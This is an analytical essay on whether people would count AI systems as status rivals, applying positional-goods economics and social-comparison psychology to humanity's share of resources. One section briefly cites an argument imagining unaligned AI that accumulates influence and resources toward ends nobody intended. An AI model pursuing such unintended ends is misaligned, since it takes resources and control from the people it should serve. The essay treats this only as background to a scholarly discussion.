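# Whether human status concerns involve AI systems as rivals or only other humans

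## Status, positional goods and humanity's share of resources

People care about how they rank as well as what they have. Economists have studied this concern since at least the end of the nineteenth century, nearly always treating other people as the rivals. People may also come to see AI systems as rivals if those systems can earn, own property and outperform humans. The wish for status might then give humans a reason to keep a large share of the world's resources, though it might give them no such reason if they continue to rank themselves only against each other.

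Suppose humans own all the world's wealth. Everyone alive then becomes ten times richer, while total wealth grows a hundredfold and AI systems come to own nine tenths of it. Because every human fortune has grown by the same factor, the richest person is still the richest and wealth ratios between households are unchanged. But humans as a group now own only a tenth of the total, which raises the question of whether anyone has lost status.

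### Status and positional goods

Status is a person's or group's standing relative to others, in wealth, ability or esteem. The people or things against which someone measures their own standing are usually called their reference group. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1899 of people straining to match the consumption of "relevant others", as Claassen (2009) paraphrases it in *Scarcity*. In the phrase "keeping up with the Joneses", the Joneses are the reference group, which usually doesn't include a billionaire on another continent.

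A person holds a positional value if they care about their place relative to others for its own sake, apart from what they have in absolute terms. People often want to be ahead for some further reason, which is not a positional value in this sense. For example, a job applicant who wants a better degree than the other candidates may care only about getting the job.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) considered a world much like the opening case. He supposed that in a hundred years everyone would be, on average, eight times better off, and asked which wants would remain. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which we feel "only if their satisfaction lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes thought that growth might satisfy the absolute needs sooner than people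 realised, but that the relative ones might be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. A man who wants to be richer than his neighbour gains nothing when both incomes go up eightfold. This is an early statement of positional value. The rivals in it are human, as one would expect in 1930, so it shouldn't be read as a considered view about machines.

Keynes also expected the basis of social status to change. Once accumulating wealth was no longer socially important, people would honour those who knew how to live well and regard the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. If he was right, a group could own very little of the world without its members feeling low in status. Humanity's share of resources is a measure of wealth, which is only one of the things people rank each other by.

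The term "positional good" came later, from Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where output can keep rising with productivity, from the positional economy, which consists of goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed way, or that deteriorate through crowding. He never defined the term precisely, and Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, shows how much later usage has varied. The economist Robert Frank applies it to goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. For the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, it means goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution, such as education when people compete for jobs. Tyssedal reconstructs Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply cannot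 be increased much without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. To cover both comparison and scarcity, this section defines a positional good as one whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have, or on outbidding others for a fixed supply.

That definition combines two kinds of good that Hirsch distinguished, and the difference between them is important once AI systems are involved.

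Houses with a view over Sydney Harbour are a good in fixed supply. Philip Hirsch, looking back on his father's book after 25 years in *Note Biografiche*, describes these views as a mark of the city's positional economy and admits that he can't afford one. The view would be just as good if nobody else wanted it, but because the supply is fixed, the houses go to the highest bidders. When all incomes rise together, their prices rise and the number of houses stays the same.

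People value other goods for the rank they give. Hirsch's example is golf club memberships in the developing world, which are so expensive that they have "little to do with the pleasure of hitting little white balls into a hole". The buyer gets a place in an elite. If the club admitted everyone, the golf might survive but the distinction would be gone. *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book, makes the general claim that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. The reason is partly arithmetic, since only one person can be president of the company however much productivity rises, as the encyclopedia.com entry *positional economy* points out.

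Hirsch drew finer distinctions than this. According to Tyssedal, he separated physical scarcity (old master paintings, natural landscapes) from "direct" social scarcity (status symbols, the satisfaction of being above others) and "incidental" social scarcity, which comes from crowding, as on a busy road or at a popular tourist spot. For present purposes the busy road belongs with the harbour view, because people want the thing itself and other users get in the way. An old master can be scarce both physically and socially, because its physical scarcity makes it a good status symbol.

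If an AI system from the opening case wants the harbour-front house, for whatever purpose, it competes with human buyers whether or not any human has ever compared themselves with it. Access to goods in fixed supply depends on the bidder's position in the distribution of wealth, so humans who are ten times richer could still lose every auction to bidders who own nine tenths of the world. The losing bidder misses out on a view, and Tyssedal stresses that this sort of competition would arise even among people who cared nothing for status. The golf club is the only one of the two cases in which the choice of reference group determines whether the AI is a rival. The AI's wealth takes nothing from a member's standing unless the member, or the people whose esteem the member wants, count the AI as someone to be ranked against.

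Experiencing something better can also make people enjoy what they have less, an effect that can be mistaken for lost status. Tyssedal points out that a pair of headphones may sound worse to its owner after an hour with a better pair, regardless of how the owner's pair ranks among all headphones. Similarly, someone may enjoy their own watercolours less after seeing what an image generator can do because they have encountered a higher standard, not necessarily because they feel outranked by the machine.

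### Why humanity's share became a question

Humanity's aggregate share is the fraction of all resources that humans together control, as opposed to AI systems acting on their own account. An aligned AI acts on behalf of the people it serves (its principals) and as they intend. The definition deliberately leaves open whether resources held by such an AI should count as its principals', which is a separate problem. The worry about humanity's share began with misaligned AI systems, which pursue ends that nobody intended.

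In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Humans might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to what they like. The symmetry argument for this, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together with 99% of the total. By the same reasoning, any starting share would persist, so it would matter a great deal who holds what when powerful AI arrives.

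All of this depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying, and flexible influence is influence that its holders can later use for whatever they turn out to want. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for argument and then listed ways it could fail.

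Replying to Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai distinguished the claim that humans can keep their share of influence from the claim that keeping it would lead to a good outcome, which depends on what people value and what the universe allows. Status bears on whether the second claim follows from the first. In Christiano's argument, resources matter because they give people more of the things they like, and rank plays no part. How large a share humans should want then depends on how quickly the benefits of more resources run out.

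For ordinary wants, the benefits of extra resources may diminish very quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would draw far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to the super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Measured by total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may also be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. If the economy grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times the size of today's entire economy.

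The 90% figure is a judgement, which Shulman and Bostrom hedge with "may", but it's plausible for food, housing, health, travel and most of what people spend money on. Christiano's figure of 99% is nearly ten thousand times the share of resources they consider. If their judgement is sound, moving from the smaller share to the larger would add at most about a tenth to what ordinary people get out of the future.

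Someone who still thinks the share itself matters can give three reasons. The first is safety, since a party with 0.01% of the resources may be unable to defend them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves regard a stable arrangement, in which neither side tramples the other, as the harder part of the problem. The second is that some aims have no upper limit. A person who wants as many flourishing human lives as possible can use every available galaxy. The third is that some goods are in fixed supply, so a richer bidder can outbid everyone else for harbour-front land, however wealthy they have become.

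Even if the small slice is secure, the person has no cosmic ambitions and the harbour houses are reserved for humans, the person might still prefer the larger share, and relative standing is an obvious reason. A ten-thousandth of a vast economy can buy nearly anything except a high place in that economy. If people hold positional values and measure themselves against AI systems, the 90% estimate leaves out something they care about, and growth can't make up for it. If they don't measure themselves against AI systems, status gives no reason to revise the estimate or to favour a large human share.

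### Three readings of who the rivals are

On the human-only reading, each person's status depends only on their standing among other humans. Many people seem to assume this when they imagine life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI*, Matthew Barnett describes a view he has met fairly often, in which material scarcity largely disappears, social status is the one scarce thing left, and humans spend their time competing with one another for it. If status works this way, nobody in the opening case has lost any, and concern for status gives no reason to care what fraction of the world humans own.

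Barnett then rejects the picture. He expects AI systems to enter human social life as friends, romantic partners and "social competitors". This amounts to the mixed reading, in which a person's reference group includes individual AI systems as well as other humans. On that reading, people in the opening case may have lost status after all, depending on how many of the new AI owners rank above them. Humanity's total share would matter only through its effect on those individual rankings.

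On the species reading, people care how humanity as a group stands against AI as a group, much as a citizen may mind their country's decline relative to a neighbour while doing well personally. Humanity's share of the world's resources is then a measure of its standing, and the fall from all of them to a tenth is a loss for everyone who cares about that standing, whatever their own place among humans.

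These are empirical claims about what people care about, and more than one could be true, since one person might have two of these concerns at once and different people might have different ones. The answer could also depend on the kind of status. A chess player might feel outclassed by an engine in ability but never think about whether the engine, or anything like it, owned more property than she did.

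## What each choice of rivals implies for humanity's share

Suppose the opening case has only three people, A, B and C, who together own everything in the world. A has 50 units of wealth, B has 30 and C has 20. Later they have 500, 300 and 200, while AI systems, which started with nothing, have 9,000. Every human is ten times richer, but humanity's share of wealth has fallen from 100% to 10%.

Write each person's wellbeing as

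v(x) + g(x/m)

where x is what the person holds and m is the average holding in their reference group. The function v gives the worth of what they have in absolute terms, such as food, housing and medicine. The function g gives the worth of their standing, and for someone without positional values it is flat. In their review of research on income and happiness, Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, write a common version as β₁ ln x + β₂ ln(x/m), where β₁ and β₂ are the weights on absolute and relative income.

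Two thought experiments suggest that g isn't flat for most people. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. So g weighs more for some goods than for others, and the single figure for wealth used here is a simplification.

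Answers to the house question also don't determine the shape of g. The owner of the smaller house is ahead by ratio (1.5 times what others have, against 0.67), by rank (top rather than bottom) and by absolute gap (1,000 square feet above the others rather than 2,000 below), so anyone who cares about any of these could give the popular answer. The three measures give different results once AI systems get rich.

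### If only humans count

On the human-only reading, m is the average human holding, which rises from 33.3 to 333.3. A has 1.5 times the average both before and after, B has 0.9 times and C has 0.6 times. The calculation leaves out the 9,000 units that AI systems own, so the result would be the same if they owned 9 million.

The same holds if humans become poorer, provided they all lose the same proportion. Suppose AI systems take nine tenths of each human's wealth, which puts A, B and C back at 50, 30 and 20 in a world that still contains 10,000 units. Their holdings and their average shrink by the same factor, so x/m stays the same for each of them. Humanity's share can therefore fall from 100% to 10% to 1% without changing g.

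The people in the example would still mind losing nine tenths of their wealth, because v falls. How much it falls depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. If v is logarithmic, every tenfold change is worth the same amount however rich people are. Clark and colleagues also consider a version that levels off, x/(x + K), where K is a constant. If K is 10, going from 50 to 500 raises its value from 0.83 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and another tenfold rise would add less than 0.02. Shulman and Bostrom's judgement that a tiny slice of a vast economy might be 90% as good as everything requires a v that levels off roughly like this.

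Replacing the ratio with rank changes nothing here. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models a person's status as their rank in the distribution of consumption of one positional good. Multiplying every human fortune by the same number leaves A first, B second and C third. But in this model people can waste some of the proceeds of growth. Almost everyone in a richer society spends more on conspicuous consumption, and a person is worse off than they would be with the same income in a poorer society. A, B and C might therefore waste part of their tenfold gain on trying to outdo each other. A larger share for humanity wouldn't prevent this, since it would only give them more to waste.

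The results differ if status depends on the absolute gap x − m, the distance from the human average. A starts 16.7 units above the average, B 3.3 below it and C 13.3 below it. After the tenfold rise, A is 166.7 above, B 33.3 below and C 133.3 below. AI wealth still isn't part of the measure, so AI growth by itself changes nobody's status. But proportional growth in human wealth widens the gaps between people, and a proportional loss narrows them. If AI systems took nine tenths of each person's wealth, B and C would gain status by this measure and only A would lose any. Oddly, then, gap-based status among humans gives everyone below the average a reason to welcome a proportional loss, though what they'd lose through v may well outweigh the gain in status.

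In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins (2021) splits the gap into the average distance to those who consume more and the average distance to those who consume less, and weights them separately. If only the distance to those who consume more reduces status, tenfold growth lowers B's and C's status and leaves A's unchanged.

Some of the evidence favours distance over rank. Economists have found that spending by the rich affects what everyone else spends. Hopkins points out that rank-based models can't produce this, because in their equilibrium each person's behaviour depends only on incomes from the lowest up to their own. But he could name perhaps only one paper that tested the two forms against each other, by Gordon D. A. Brown and colleagues in 2008, and a mixture of rank and distance fitted its data best. This is too little evidence to settle on one form of g, so the rest of the argument uses several.

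### Adding AI systems to the average

On the mixed reading, m averages over humans and AI systems together, so it depends on how many AI systems there are as well as how much they own. In the last four rows of the table, AI systems own 9,000 units in total, and only their number varies.

| Who is in the reference group | Average holding | A | B | C | A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans, at the start | 33.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1st of 3 |
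| Three humans, later | 333.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1st of 3 |
| With one AI holding 9,000 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2nd of 4 |
| With nine AIs holding 1,000 each | 833.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 10th of 12 |
| With 27 AIs holding 333.3 each | 333.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1st of 30 |
| With 9,000 AIs holding 1 each | 1.1 | 450 | 270 | 180 | 1st of 9,003 |

If nine AI systems with 1,000 units each count as rivals, A's wealth falls from 1.5 times the average to 0.6 times, B's to 0.36 and C's to 0.24. If 9,000 systems share the same AI wealth instead, A has about 450 times the average and C, the poorest human, has 180 times. Humanity holds 10% of the total wealth in both cases.

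A person's ratio to the average equals their fraction of all human wealth, times humanity's share, times the number of group members. With nine AI systems, A's ratio is 0.5 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.6. With 27, the average AI is exactly as rich as the average human, and everyone's ratio is what it was before AI had any wealth. The ratios fall if the systems are fewer and richer, and rise if they are more numerous and poorer. Rank can change even when the ratio doesn't. With 27 systems, B, who has 300 units, has the same ratio as before but drops from second of three to 29th of 30, because every AI system has slightly more.

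Human rivals are usually easy to count, but it's much less clear what counts as one AI rival. A company might run thousands of copies of a single model, which share the same weights and draw on one account. If the copies then split the account between them, nobody becomes richer or poorer, yet on the mixed reading every human's status may change. People probably react only to the rivals they notice, not to every copy, so the effect of AI wealth on status would depend on what they happen to perceive as a single competitor, perhaps a brand, a robot or a voice on the phone.

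Using rank doesn't remove the difficulty. *Equilibria in ordinal status games* (Kukushkin, 2018) analyses games in which status depends on how many others are above you, so adding 9,000 poor AI systems would leave C in third place. *The Model to Beat*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers outcomes that depend on percentile rank instead. By that measure, the same 9,000 systems would lift C from the bottom of the group to above 99.9% of it, but it's hard to believe that C would feel higher in status.

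If g is logarithmic, the number of AI systems affects whether people have lost status overall, but not how much they would gain from a larger share. The formula becomes a sum of three logarithms, so doubling humanity's share adds β₂ ln 2 to everyone's status whether there are nine AI systems or 9,000, as long as their number stays fixed. If g is proportional to the ratio itself, the number of systems affects both, and an extra percentage point of share adds about 750 times as much status with 9,000 systems as with nine.

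The logarithmic version also gives a rough idea of whether lost status could outweigh a tenfold rise in income. With nine AI systems, every human's ratio to the average falls to two fifths of what it was, a loss of 0.92β₂. Becoming ten times richer adds 2.30β₁. People are worse off overall only if relative income weighs more than two and a half times as much as absolute income.

Some studies point to a weight at least that large. Among those that Clark and colleagues review, Clark and Oswald (1996) found that British workers' own income and the predicted income of similar people had equal and opposite effects on job satisfaction. John Helliwell and Haifang Huang (2005) found the same pattern for life satisfaction in Canada, using neighbours as the comparison. Taken at face value, these results mean that β₁ is close to zero and raising everyone's income makes nobody happier. But these studies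 fitted g to people's comparisons with colleagues and neighbours, so they may indicate how much it hurts to fall behind someone in the reference group, but they don't test whether that group would include an AI system.

The species reading needs its own term because it doesn't depend on a person's individual holdings. Clark and colleagues do something similar for countries. They keep the individual's comparison with compatriots and add a term for the country's average income relative to the average across a set of countries, so that people also gain from living somewhere relatively successful. If we copy that term with humanity as the country, the counting problem returns. The average human holds 0.4 times the overall average when there are nine AI systems and about 300 times the overall average when there are 9,000.

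The species reading avoids the problem only if it compares total holdings rather than holdings per head. Humans hold 1,000 of the world's 10,000 units, which is a tenth however the AI systems divide the rest. Totals seem the more natural measure when people worry about being a junior partner in their own world. Luxembourg, for example, is far richer per head than China, but people generally regard China as more powerful.

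### How much an extra point of share is worth

In this example, the world's wealth is fixed at 10,000 units, and A, B and C always split humanity's share 5 to 3 to 2. If only other humans count as rivals, the size of humanity's share doesn't affect their status, whether status depends on wealth ratios or on rank.

If the group includes nine equally rich AI systems and status is measured by rank, each human's rank rises in a single step, on overtaking all nine at once. A overtakes them when humanity's share reaches about 18%, B at about 27% and C at about 36%. Near each of these points, a small change in the share matters a good deal to one person. Below 18%, all three humans rank beneath all nine AI systems, and above 36%, a larger share improves nobody's rank. Concern for rank therefore gives people a reason to stay ahead of the AI systems but, once all nine have passed them, no reason to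 prefer a 10% share to a 1% share. If the AI systems' wealth varies a lot, the steps are smaller and closer together, but a human poorer than the poorest AI system still has no rank left to lose to AI systems.

Status measured by distance changes with every percentage point of humanity's share. If status depends on the gap between a person's holding and the group average, each extra point adds 50 units to A's gap and 20 to C's, whatever share humanity starts with. Status that is directly proportional to the ratio also rises linearly. On either view, going from 1% to 10% adds a tenth as much status as going from 10% to 100%.

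A logarithmic g makes those two moves equally valuable, because each is a tenfold increase. If humans started with Shulman and Bostrom's slice of 0.01%, reaching 1% would give them half the status they could gain by going on to own everything. Someone with this kind of g therefore has a strong reason to avoid a tiny share but a fairly weak reason to insist on a very large one. The logarithm also implies that status falls without limit as the share approaches zero. That shouldn't be taken too literally, since economists chose the form to fit differences between human incomes, not a world where the average rival is thousands of times richer.

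The group's standing can also be a matter of rank. Someone who cares only about humanity being the leading party has a threshold at 50% and considers 49% as bad as 1%. Someone else may care about the share itself, so that each percentage point counts equally, or may feel that the first few percent matter most because they make the difference between being a minor power and being irrelevant. The phrase "humanity's standing" could refer to any of these concerns.

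Where the reason does vary with humanity's share, growth makes it relatively more important, much as Keynes expected of relative needs. If v levels off in a very rich future and AI systems are in the reference group, status could be much of what people still want.

### When the share still matters among human rivals

The human-only result assumes that all human fortunes change in the same proportion, that v depends only on wealth, and that wealth directly determines a person's status. Any of these assumptions could fail.

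In the harbour-front example, if there are 100 plots and everyone, including AI systems, spends the same fraction of their wealth on them, each bidder gets plots in proportion to their wealth. A, B and C start with 50, 30 and 20 plots. After the change, each is ten times richer, but they have only 5, 3 and 2 plots. Their ratios to each other are the same, but they have lost 90% of the land.

This gives humans a reason to care about their share, but people who cared nothing for status would have the same reason. The loss therefore belongs in v, which now has to include land separately from wealth. Clark and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, which notes that other people's incomes can also matter by raising prices and then sets that effect aside. Since only access to the land is at stake, a rule reserving it for humans would work as well as a larger share, if humans could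 rely on the rule.

Frank argued that high rank is useful because it secures the best schools and health care. The economist David Friedman objected in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that this confuses absolute with relative value, since the value of good care to him doesn't depend on other people. Friedman seems right about health care, at least where more money can train more doctors. Frank has a better case with schools, because some will be below average however much everybody spends, and a household that doesn't keep pace with local spending on housing has to send its children to one of them. But the competitors for school places are other parents, not AI systems, which have no children. AI wealth crowds humans out only of things that AI systems, or those who act for them, want, and these are more likely to include land and energy than school places.

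The result is different if the losses are uneven. Suppose humans again end up with 1,000 units between them, but A has 800, B has 150 and C has 50. B has five times as much as at the start, but has dropped from 0.9 to 0.45 times the human average, and C has dropped from 0.6 to 0.15. Both have lost status to other humans by the ratio measure, though nobody has lost any by rank, since the order is the same.

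B and C have lost status in the full sense, but not because humanity's share fell. If humans owned all 10,000 units and split them in the same proportions, B and C would stand just as low. The share matters only if it shrinks in a way that hurts some people more than others, for instance if wages disappear but dividends don't, or if a few people own the AI. Keeping the share up would then be one way to protect B and C. Redistribution among humans would be another, and might well cost less.

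It is also unclear who loses when incomes change unevenly. Hopkins and Kornienko find in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* that raising the incomes of the poorest helps them but intensifies competition, which can leave people in the middle worse off even if their own incomes also rise. Hopkins finds that when people compare themselves both up and down and status depends on distance, higher incomes at the top can lead the middle classes to consume more and end up worse off, even though their own incomes haven't changed. In an earlier survey, *Inequality, Happiness and Relative Concerns* (2008), Hopkins found that common models of relative concern differ even on whether inequality raises or lowers happiness. So the claim that AI-driven inequality among humans will lower most people's status depends on a particular choice of g.

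AI wealth might also affect people who never compare themselves with AI. Frank describes how top earners who build bigger houses change what people slightly below them consider acceptable, and how those people then do the same to the next group down. He links this to growth in the median new American house from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase he says traditional theories predict. House sizes have other causes, so the figures are only suggestive. But if A alone came to see AI systems as rivals and spent accordingly, B would feel the effects through A, and C through B. B and C would be in ordinary status competition with other humans, but the mixed reading would apply to A, whose spending started it.

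The remaining difficulty is that people can't see each other's bank balances. Frank notes in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. People therefore show their rank with things others can see, such as art, and a rich AI system could buy those things up. *Auctions with Prestige Motives* (Bos and Truyts, 2014) models auctions in which bidders care about what an outside observer will infer about them from the result.

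Suppose A's prestige rests on an old master, and an AI system outbids A for the next one. A may lose some esteem among humans even though no one's wealth has changed. On the human-only reading, this loss of status is limited, because a marker of rank only has to distinguish humans from each other, and A can switch to anything that B and C can't afford. An observer who saw A drop out last among the human bidders would also still learn that A was willing to pay more than B or C. Some markers took centuries to acquire their prestige, and losing many of them at once could leave people unsure for a while who ranked where. Setting aside a few paintings for human buyers, or having a golf club that admits only humans, would do much to fix that, at a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. If A would still be unhappy because an AI system owns the best pictures, then A is comparing themselves with the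 AI, and the human-only reading no longer describes them.

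## How people choose whom to compare themselves with

Whether A would ever compare themselves with the AI that bought the painting depends on how people choose whom to compare themselves with. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1950s, but almost always with human rivals in mind, so applying their theories to AI means extending them.

### Similar others

*A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (Festinger, 1954) proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their own opinions and abilities. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes*, Festinger thought that people try objective tests first and turn to other people when they have none. For example, a runner can use a stopwatch, but someone who wonders whether they are a good storyteller has to compare themselves with other storytellers.

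Festinger's similarity hypothesis holds that the wider the gap in ability between two people, the less they tend to compare themselves with each other, whichever of them is ahead. One of his examples was a chess beginner, who doesn't compare himself with the masters. A beginner can learn about his own ability from losing to another beginner, but almost nothing from losing to a master.

Festinger's hypothesis implies that people compare themselves with AI most when its ability is close to their own, and less as it becomes much better than they are. For example, a translator has no reason to measure herself against machine translation while its output is poor. Once it is about as good as her own work, she may compare the two every day. When it is far better and faster than any human, she may stop comparing, much as accountants don't measure their long division against a calculator's. Machine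 translation matches weaker translators before stronger ones, so the rivalry would last longer for the profession as a whole than for any one translator.

People may be most interested in comparing themselves with someone slightly better than they are, because, as Festinger also thought, they feel a push to improve their abilities. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled experiments in which participants chose whom to compare themselves with. When the only options were someone better or someone worse, and nothing had threatened the participants' view of themselves, they strongly preferred someone better.

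Festinger's hypothesis was about abilities and opinions. If it also holds for wealth, it changes the results for the mixed reading, which so far has given every AI system in the reference group the same weight as every human. He gave no formula for how fast comparison fades as the difference grows, so the table uses two possible ones. It shows A's wealth as a multiple of the group average, with A, B and C holding 500, 300 and 200 units as before. In the third column, someone twice or half as rich as A gets half the weight, and someone ten times as rich gets a tenth. In the last column, those weights are a quarter and a hundredth.

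| AI systems in A's reference group | Everyone counts equally | Weight falls in proportion to the gap | Weight falls with the square of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Nine holding 1,000 each | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| One holding 9,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| One holding 90,000 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.18 |

Nine AI systems twice as rich as A lower A's standing by a lot in every column. A single giant holding 9,000 also lowers it a lot if everyone counts equally or if attention falls in proportion to the gap, but has little effect if attention falls with the square of the gap. In the proportional case, making the giant ten times richer hardly matters, because A gives it a tenth of the attention. If attention falls faster than that, A's standing partly recovers as the giant grows, and is higher when humanity owns about 1% of the world than when it owns 10%. So if Festinger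 was right about whom people compare themselves with, then on the mixed reading humans have a reason to worry about AI systems somewhat richer than themselves. How much reason they have to worry about the vastly richer systems that people usually imagine depends on how quickly attention falls as the gap grows.

A later version of the hypothesis makes AI a less likely rival even when it performs as well as a person. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) discusses this version, in which the psychologists George Goethals and John Darley argued that what matters is similarity on attributes related to the ability. A swimmer who wants to know how good she is looks at other swimmers of her age and sex who train about as much as she does. If they beat her, she can't put it down to age or practice. An AI translator that has read far more text than any human could, and never gets tired,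 differs from a human translator on nearly every attribute of this kind, so the human could lose to it without concluding anything about her own talent.

This refinement seems more plausible than the original for cases like cars and sprinters, where people ignored the machine well before it was hopelessly far ahead. But it describes what people do when they want accurate information about themselves. Someone who wants to be admired, or to keep a client, may have to care about a rival even if the contest reveals little about talent.

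### Closeness, and what a person stakes their pride on

Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model starts from a different motive, people's desire to think well of themselves. Another person's success can help or hurt. According to *Some affective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* (Tesser et al., 1988), when someone else does better at a task that is highly relevant to a person's idea of themselves, the threat is greater the closer that someone is. When the task isn't relevant, closeness has the opposite effect, and people enjoy reflected glory. A novelist may suffer when her sister wins a literary prize but boast when the same sister wins a tennis tournament. Closeness includes friendship, family ties, physical proximity and similarity. A stranger's success should have little effect either way.

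Applied to AI, this model predicts that the better the machine performs, the more it should hurt, even when the machine is far ahead, as long as the AI stays close to the person and the domain still matters to them. An illustrator who works beside an image generator all day could therefore feel worse each year as it improves, even when the gap is so wide that Festinger's hypothesis would predict she loses interest in comparing herself with it. Her accountant, who doesn't care about being good at illustration, might use the same generator for birthday cards and feel rather proud of the results.

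It is unclear how close an AI can be to someone. It can be in the room and speak in a familiar voice, but it has no shared childhood or family connection with the user. AI wealth will usually be more distant than AI ability, since a trading system that owns a billion dollars in a data centre is about as remote from most people as a foreign billionaire. Tesser's model would then predict rivalry over skills that people use alongside AI and very little over the resources that AI systems own, which are the ones relevant to humanity's share.

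The model also predicts how people will defend themselves. They can work harder, decide that the domain never mattered much to them, or distance themselves from the rival. Saying "It's only a machine" might be a way of creating that distance. People who deny that AI is a rival may feel no rivalry, or they may be defending themselves against it. Their denials are therefore weak evidence that only humans count as rivals, but this ambiguity also makes Tesser's model hard to refute with interviews alone. An experimenter would have to vary how close the AI seems, or how much the task matters, and measure whether people's opinion of themselves changes.

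### Comparisons that people don't choose

Festinger's hypothesis is mainly about whom people seek out for comparison, but much of the time they don't get to choose. A colleague may read out her sales figures, or a friend's holiday photographs may appear on their phone. Psychologists call the other person in such cases a forced referent, and they study how people react to the comparison.

Gerber and colleagues analysed these reactions separately from people's choices of whom to compare themselves with. By far the dominant reaction was contrast, in which people rate themselves lower after seeing someone better and higher after seeing someone worse. When experimenters varied how well participants stood relative to others, the estimated standardised effect on participants' ratings of their own ability was between −0.65 and −0.75, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. The minus sign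 indicates contrast. For novel attributes, on which participants had no earlier opinion of themselves, the effect was between −0.5 and −0.6.

Some of the experiments also prompted participants to think about differences before making the comparison. Contrast remained, at between −0.27 and −0.44, even though the prompt should have removed it if people simply ignored dissimilar others. This effect is smaller than the others, but it comes from a different set of studies, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much dissimilarity matters.

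These results count against the prediction that AI will stop mattering once it is far ahead. The translator may not want to compare herself with the software, but if its version appears beside hers on every job, she may feel the contrast anyway. This kind of exposure is already common. Reich and Teeny, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, asked 150 social media users how much of what they saw was made by generative AI. On average, they guessed 29% of the humour and 42% of the visual art. The guesses may be wrong, but they are still relevant because people can compare themselves with a machine only if they believe it made what they are seeing.

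Exposure alone may not be enough to prompt comparison. Reich and Teeny note that earlier research looked almost exclusively at comparisons with other people, because comparison was thought to need at least moderate similarity. They argue that generative AI now meets this condition because people see it as partly human, and they test the idea in experiments on AI-made work. The contrast in Gerber's data shows that people react to human rivals who seem unlike them. It doesn't show that people react to whatever outperforms them, because even participants told to look for differences were comparing themselves with another student.

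Forced comparison also matters less for wealth than for ability. People can see an AI's drawing as soon as somebody posts it, but an AI's wealth, like a person's, is mostly hidden unless newspapers publish lists of the richest systems. The effects in these experiments are mostly immediate, and a lower self-rating a few minutes after a comparison doesn't necessarily lead to years of lower wellbeing.

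### Deprived as a person, or as a member of a group

People can compare their group with other groups, as well as themselves with other individuals. In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), the sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished egoistic deprivation, which is resentment of one's own place within a group, from fraternalistic deprivation, which is resentment of the group's place. A well-paid miner might be content with his rank among miners but feel strongly that miners as a class get too little. His badly paid workmate might have both complaints, or only the personal one.

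If the group is humanity, egoistic deprivation corresponds to the human-only reading and fraternalistic deprivation to the species reading. Deprivation on the mixed reading is also egoistic. In the opening case, the richest human has no egoistic complaint but could still have a strong fraternalistic one. The poorest human may feel low in status among humans and not care at all about humanity's share. Researchers who asked people only how satisfied they were with their own position would miss the richest human's complaint and might mistake the poorest human's for resentment of AI.

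Even if Festinger's hypothesis is right about individuals, it doesn't rule out the species reading, because people can also feel deprived by comparison with their own past. On Runciman's account, people are relatively deprived of something if they lack it, want it, think it feasible that they should have it, and see that others have it or that they themselves once did. Someone who remembers when humans owned everything can therefore feel that humanity has lost status without seeing AI systems as similar to humans in any way.

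The feasibility condition works in the other direction. If AI ownership came to look permanent, people might stop thinking that humans could have a larger share, and by Runciman's definition they would then no longer be deprived of it. People born after the change would have no memory of anything else. Runciman's research suggests that this kind of acceptance is common. In his 1962 survey of England and Wales, manual workers mostly compared themselves with people in similar situations, so they felt much less resentment than the actual inequality would suggest. Large gaps between groups can evidently last a long time without causing much fraternalistic deprivation. Such deprivation also requires people to think of humanity as "us", which they may do less readily than miners do with other miners.

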